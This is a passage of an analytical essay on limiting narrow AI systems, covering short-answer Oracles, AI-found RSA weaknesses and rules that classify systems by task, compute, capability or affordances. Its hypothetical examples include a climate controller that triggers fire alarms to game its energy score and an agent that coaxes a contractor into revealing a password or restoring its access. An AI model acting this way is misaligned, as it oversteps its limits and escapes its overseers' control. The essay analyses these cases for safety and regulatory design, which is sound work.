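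Short answers still make the ceiling easier to find. With a one-bit answer, the ministry has to examine only two responses, whereas with twenty bits it would have to examine more than a million. The ministry could test both vaccines in trials and consult the Oracle only if both proved acceptable. Alice cannot do the same for her question about AI policy, because nobody can run a trial to show that both policies would turn out tolerably.

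### Correct answers that break old keys

A correct answer can also do harm. A service might take a whole number and return one of its prime factors, which a checker confirms by division. Given 15, it might return 3. RSA, a widely used method for protecting data and signing software, depends on large numbers being too hard to factor. If the service became good enough to factor a 1,024-bit RSA number, an answer of about 512 bits would break the key.

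Limiting the service to yes-or-no answers would not prevent someone from using it to break a key. About 512 questions of the form "is the smallest prime factor greater than this number?" would be enough to find the factor. The service would be doing only arithmetic, and every answer would be true and permitted. Limiting its inputs would help more. If the service accepted only numbers below a million, it could not break any key of this size, however capable it became.

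AI systems have recently made progress on problems of this kind. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind announced on 6 November 2026 that its AI agents, with human guidance, had found two weaknesses in outdated 1,024-bit RSA systems. DeepMind researchers Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led the work with two outside cryptographers, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

One finding concerns forged digital signatures. In an isolated simulation, a program written by Google DeepMind's AI agents matched the result of an earlier academic study with 3.5 times less computing time. For a harder type of forgery, DeepMind calculates that a new approach is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one, but it has not measured this. The other finding reduces the average cost of attacking each additional key about thirtyfold when many keys are attacked at once. DeepMind did not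 attack any real systems, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

The agents worked only on mathematics, but their results matter elsewhere because some people still rely on old keys. If everyone had already replaced those keys, the results would mainly interest specialists. This supports the general point that better answers to the same kind of question can have larger consequences. It is not evidence that very short answers are dangerous, because DeepMind published two technical papers, which contain far more than a few bits.

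In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They say these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Exploiting them was therefore a reachable outcome long before any AI system could find them. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and say they are not an immediate threat. Zvi (2026) cautions in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that, as far as outsiders know, nothing has been "cracked".

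*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released on results from an internal research version of Claude. One presents new ways a future quantum computer could attack recent encryption standards, but the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of this type of encryption.

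### Where extra skill buys little

Barak and Edelman argue that greater skill has diminishing returns in long-term strategy. Events involving many people over many years are chaotic, so small differences grow until nobody can predict the result. Beyond that point, even a very capable forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as engineering, scientific research and hacking. They think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

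A simple equation shows why better information may help so little. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) doubles a small error in x at every step, on average. Someone who knows the starting value to one part in a million can predict about twenty steps, and knowing it a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more.

By this argument, Alice's question about AI policy is less dangerous than Bob fears, but also less useful. If nobody can foresee which policy would lead to a hostile AI decades later, an Oracle cannot reliably choose that policy to serve a bad goal or warn Alice against it.

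Barak and Edelman suggest that jobs with longer horizons depend less on cognitive skill. They cite figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on the cognitive test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above average, but earned three times as much as the doctors.

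These figures are weak evidence about systems far beyond the human range, because the two groups differ by less than half a standard deviation. In the same data, heads of larger companies had higher scores, while heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees were only 0.4 above average. This pattern suggests that skill may help in leadership as well.

A stronger reply is that people can often control a system they can't predict far ahead. Touchette and Lloyd study the same kind of equation, with a controller that can make small changes to the multiplier, which is 4 in the example above. When x comes close to a target value, the controller measures it and makes a correction. To keep x there, the controller must gather at least as much information at each step as the chaos destroys, which is about one bit when errors double, but it doesn't have to predict x twenty steps ahead. A capable AI system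 might steer a market in a similar way, by watching what happened and adjusting its plan each day.

Such control requires constant measurement and repeated action. An Oracle that answers a single question cannot correct its course, so chaos limits what it can achieve in the long run. But if people consult an Oracle every morning and give it the latest news, it could correct its course through them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule that the reward must depend only on the next answer therefore matters even if each answer is very short.

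Chaos does not protect people when an answer has a quick and certain effect. The factors of an RSA number never change, and anyone who learns them can use them immediately. Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will become better than people at hacking, but argue that people will also have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks and can use them to secure their systems. For cryptography, this defense works only if people replace vulnerable keys before attackers can break them.

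## Rules that classify a system by task, capability or interface

The designer of an Oracle can decide how many bits it may send, but a regulator has to write one rule that inspectors can apply to thousands of systems that other people design, install and later alter. Existing laws and proposals classify systems by different criteria, such as their task, skill or connections. Each criterion implies a view about where the danger in a narrow system comes from.

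To compare them, imagine an office block whose owner could install any of three controllers. All have the same nominal domain, building climate control.

- The *table controller* looks up the time and indoor temperature in a fixed table and sets the boiler accordingly. A separate switch, which no software can override, cuts off the heating at 28 degrees.
- The *learning controller* tries different settings in the real building and keeps those that save energy without causing complaints. It sends commands over the building's network, which also serves the ventilation, door locks and fire alarm.
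- The *agent* is a language model with a command line and an email account. It can write and run programs, and it can ask people to do things.

The table controller's switch limits harm in only one direction. A fault that left the heating off during a hard frost could still burst the pipes, so the owner would also need a switch that turns the heating on near freezing.

The learning controller could also save energy by setting off the fire alarm. This would empty the building, so the ventilation could slow down without anyone inside complaining about the temperature. The controller could learn that the command saves energy without knowing what a fire alarm is. The agent might work out the same method from the network's manual, and it could also email a contractor to ask for a password.

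A rule based on the task name would treat all three alike.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes judging systems by three properties.

| Property | When a system is strong in it | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
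| Generality | It can do a wide range of tasks, including some outside its training, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero learned to play several different games. Both come from Google DeepMind.

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties, because such systems could replace people or escape their control. The proposed rules are therefore stricter for systems that are strong in more of the properties. A system that is weak in all three faces no requirements. A system that is strong in one may need approval before deployment, depending on its use. If a system is strong in two, the developer must register before training and later submit a *safety case*, a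 documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training starts.

Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it uses little computing power.

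This scheme ranks the three controllers sensibly. The table controller is probably weak in all three properties. The learning controller is strong in two of them, because it acts alone and may outperform engineers. An agent built on a leading language model is strong in all three.

But the ranking does not depend on what a system is connected to. If the owner gave the learning controller a private cable that reached only the heating valves, it would be just as autonomous and intelligent. Its safety case would be easier to write, but its tier would stay the same. If someone used the table controller to cool a vaccine store, where a fault could ruin the stock, it would still face no requirements.

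Aguirre allows some exceptions, such as an expert virology system, which should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and only answers questions. This is presumably because people could act on its answers. Aguirre also warns that increasing one property tends to increase the others. Driving reliably, for example, requires extensive knowledge of the world, even though it sounds like a narrow task.

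### Is "controllable" already a test of the interface?

Aguirre lists AlphaGo among the least problematic systems because it is "capable but narrow and very controllable". AlphaGo fits the scheme well because it is strong in intelligence but does not take complex real-world actions or learn new kinds of task.

MuZero fits less well. Its developer would have to register it and submit a safety case because it is strong in both generality and intelligence, even though, like AlphaGo, it only chooses moves in games. Learning more games made MuZero more general but didn't give it a way to act outside games.

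The word "controllable" is therefore important. Aguirre explains that people should make the key decisions, and that any system acting by itself needs a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee should consist of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. For AlphaGo, the obvious reason is its interface, because the surrounding software ignores everything except a legal move.

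AlphaGo's narrow training would not be a good enough reason, because the evolved tic-tac-toe network was also trained narrowly, and it won games by crashing its opponents' programs.

"Narrow" is ambiguous in a similar way. Aguirre describes narrow AI as having predictable scope and behaviour, even when its results are surprising. But the rule for reduced liability defines it as having a fixed and limited scope of tasks and operations, for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. The learning controller seems to meet the second definition, so an inspector who read only its design documents might approve it, even though nobody would have predicted the fire drills.

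Aguirre partly answers this by requiring a developer to get its safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor, who could inspect the network. But the assurance would then come from the auditor's check of the interface, and the label "narrow" would add little.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, classifies most systems by *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies when supplying the system. It bans some practices and treats certain uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

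The law firm CMS (2026) notes that the EU AI Act applies in phases. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
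| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products, such as medical devices |

The amendments also changed the definition of a *safety component*, one of the main grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The preamble to the official version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that the provider determines whether a system's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. Classification therefore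 starts with the provider's description, but the possible consequences of failure can override it.

The table controller probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and this controller follows a table that people wrote. The provider of the learning controller could describe it as an optimiser, but the override should still apply if a malfunction could lock people in or silence the fire alarm, provided that someone knows what else is on the network. The same test applies to the agent.

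Even a controller that is a safety component is high-risk only if it is part of critical infrastructure, such as a town's heating supply, or part of a type of product that the listed safety laws cover and that needs an outside assessment. Many office controllers would fall outside the high-risk duties.

The phrase "failure or malfunction" also fits specification gaming poorly. If the learning controller starts fire drills to save energy, no part has broken, and its score has gone up. A court might still call this a malfunction because the provider never intended it, but the amended definition does not settle the question. A controller whose only possible harm is burst pipes is also hard to classify, because the definition of a safety component mentions property but the override for optimisation systems mentions only health and safety.

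The new ban on sexual images is more direct. It covers a system, whatever its stated purpose, if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its capabilities or design make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes. Lawmakers could write this rule because they had a particular outcome in mind. A similar rule for climate controllers would need a list of unacceptable outcomes, which might not include the fire drills.

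### Training compute

For general-purpose models, the Act uses capability as a criterion and computing power as a first approximation to it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. The Act's preamble says this threshold should change over time and be supplemented with benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

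By Aguirre's estimates, about 1,000 of the H100 chips common in early 2025 can perform 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the threshold in about 116 days. Aguirre estimates that training a leading model at that time took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the agent's model would probably exceed the threshold. The resulting duties would fall on the model's developer, and they would be the same whether the model answered trivia questions or had access to the building's passwords.

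The threshold also misses highly skilled narrow systems. Training AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took and 50,000 times below the threshold. Yet Aguirre rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence and GPT-4 as weak. Aguirre accepts that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, but values it because regulators can measure it.

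Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that developers now combine several models with other software and hardware, which makes a single model a poor target for regulation. It also argues that rules based on use can be more burdensome than rules based on models, because compliance costs discourage people from adopting AI.

Some criteria sound like measures of capability but separate systems no better than the task name does. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests that policymakers could limit a rule to systems that use sensors and physical devices to perceive and change their environment, or to systems that make decisions without human involvement. All three climate controllers meet both criteria.

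### Treating affordances as a separate variable

Sharkey and colleagues assess a system's abilities separately from its affordances, which are what its surroundings allow it to do. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, its reachable capabilities are what it could do after gaining more affordances, and its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible set of affordances. For example, a chatbot stored on a disk has the absolute capability to converse, but it can't talk to anyone until somebody runs it. Reachable capabilities depend partly on the system's skill, unlike the outcomes reachable through an interface.

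If the owner blocks the agent's web access, browsing remains one of its absolute capabilities, while its contextual capabilities include running programs and sending email. If the agent could persuade a contractor to restore its web access, browsing would also be a reachable capability. The table controller has no comparable way to extend what it can do.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend more auditing as either capabilities or affordances increase, and a new audit whenever someone proposes to expand the affordances. Under this rule, a proposal to connect the lifts to the building's network would require an audit, even though the learning controller's task, skill and training computation would stay the same. The rule would also require an audit before the controller started learning in the occupied building, because a system that trains in the real world can do harm before its official deployment.

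*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* proposes a related test, under which an agent faces stricter controls the more actions it can take with its tools, such as changing its own permissions. This test would cover the agent, but it might underrate the learning controller, whose only action is to send network commands, which can seem minor if no one lists the devices that obey them.

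Sharkey and colleagues think capability still matters when a system's affordances are limited. Even a system connected only to a researchers' terminal might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. More capable systems are also more attractive to thieves and may be better at copying themselves elsewhere, so affordances may increase with capabilities.

But capability is hard to measure. Tests can show that a system is able to do something, but they can't prove that it is unable to. This is one reason Stix and colleagues, in later work from the same organisation, focus instead on a system's deployment, affordances and permissions. They also recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Under this approach, the table controller would get more attention in a vaccine store than in an office.

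### Bounded AI

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes limiting a system's capabilities as well as its effects. The system should be good at its task but too weak in other respects to get around its restrictions. The specification should describe how large the system's effects can be, and how reliably people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain.

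For the learning controller, a specification might look like this:

| | Limit on effects | How people can interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor climate | Hardware keeps the temperature between 16 and 26 degrees | The caretaker switches to manual control |
| Everything else | A filter blocks all commands except those to the heating valves | The caretaker unplugs the network cable |

The controller would count as bounded if this information were enough to conclude that it would not cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz stresses that the specification must describe the whole system, because tools can widen a model's capabilities and monitoring can narrow them. People must also understand the domain well, which for now rules out automating AI safety research as a whole.

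Mateusz suggests forbidding certain capabilities in several systems. For example, an AI laboratory assistant that tests drugs should not be good at modelling human psychology, and a programming agent should not be able to insert *backdoors* (hidden ways into software). But a programmer who knows enough to detect and remove backdoors can probably also write one. Mateusz recognises the general problem and calls a domain high-risk if the capabilities needed for large benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage.

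The evidence that developers can separate capabilities from one another is mixed. Mateusz points out that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. Nobody designed that gap as a safeguard, and Mateusz says it is unclear how long such gaps will last. People with dyslexia or dyscalculia show that a specific weakness can coexist with normal general intelligence. But people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that some human abilities share a common basis.

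A commenter on the post doubts that researchers know how to build a system that reasons extremely well in one domain without also reasoning well in general. The commenter also expects other developers to build unbounded systems anyway. Critics of *tool AI*, which leaves all actions to people, similarly objected that autonomous agents are often more useful, which gives developers a reason to get around the restriction. Mateusz thinks bounded AI reduces this incentive because it allows agents to act within a narrow domain.

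The agent in the office block would probably not qualify. It might need to persuade tenants to close their windows, and the same skill could help it persuade a contractor to reveal a password. The owner could instead limit it to a few fixed messages and replace its command line with the filtered valve commands. The language model would be just as persuasive but would have little opportunity to use that skill.

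### What the checks cost

| Criterion | What an inspector must do | A change that could add danger without changing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task name | Read the product description | Giving the controller an email account |
| Training compute | Check the developer's records | Connecting the model to the door locks |
| Aguirre's three properties | Judge the system's autonomy, range of tasks and skill | Moving the table controller to a vaccine store |
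| The Act's safety-component test | Work out what a malfunction could do | Rewarding the controller in a way that favours fire drills |
| Capabilities and affordances | Test the system, list its affordances and repeat this after changes | Adding an affordance that nobody recognises |
| Bounded AI | Verify every limit and test for forbidden capabilities | Teaching the model a forbidden skill that the tests miss |

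The easiest useful check tests the table controller's hardware. A technician can warm the sensor past 28 degrees and see within minutes whether the heating stops. The result still holds if someone later replaces the table with a superhuman program, as long as the switch still works and the new program can't reach anything else.

The learning controller takes more work, because someone must find every device that accepts its commands. A filter that restricts those commands makes this easier. With twenty valves and ten settings each, there are only 200 permitted commands, and a technician could try them all. But there are about 10^23 sequences of ten commands, too many to test, so the owner would still need hardware temperature limits, which work regardless of the sequence, as a price cap does.

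Nobody can make such a list for the agent, because its command line accepts any program and the people it emails can do anything a person can do. An inspector would have to rely heavily on tests of the agent's capabilities and repeat them whenever the developer updated the model. The owner might find it cheaper to remove the command line.
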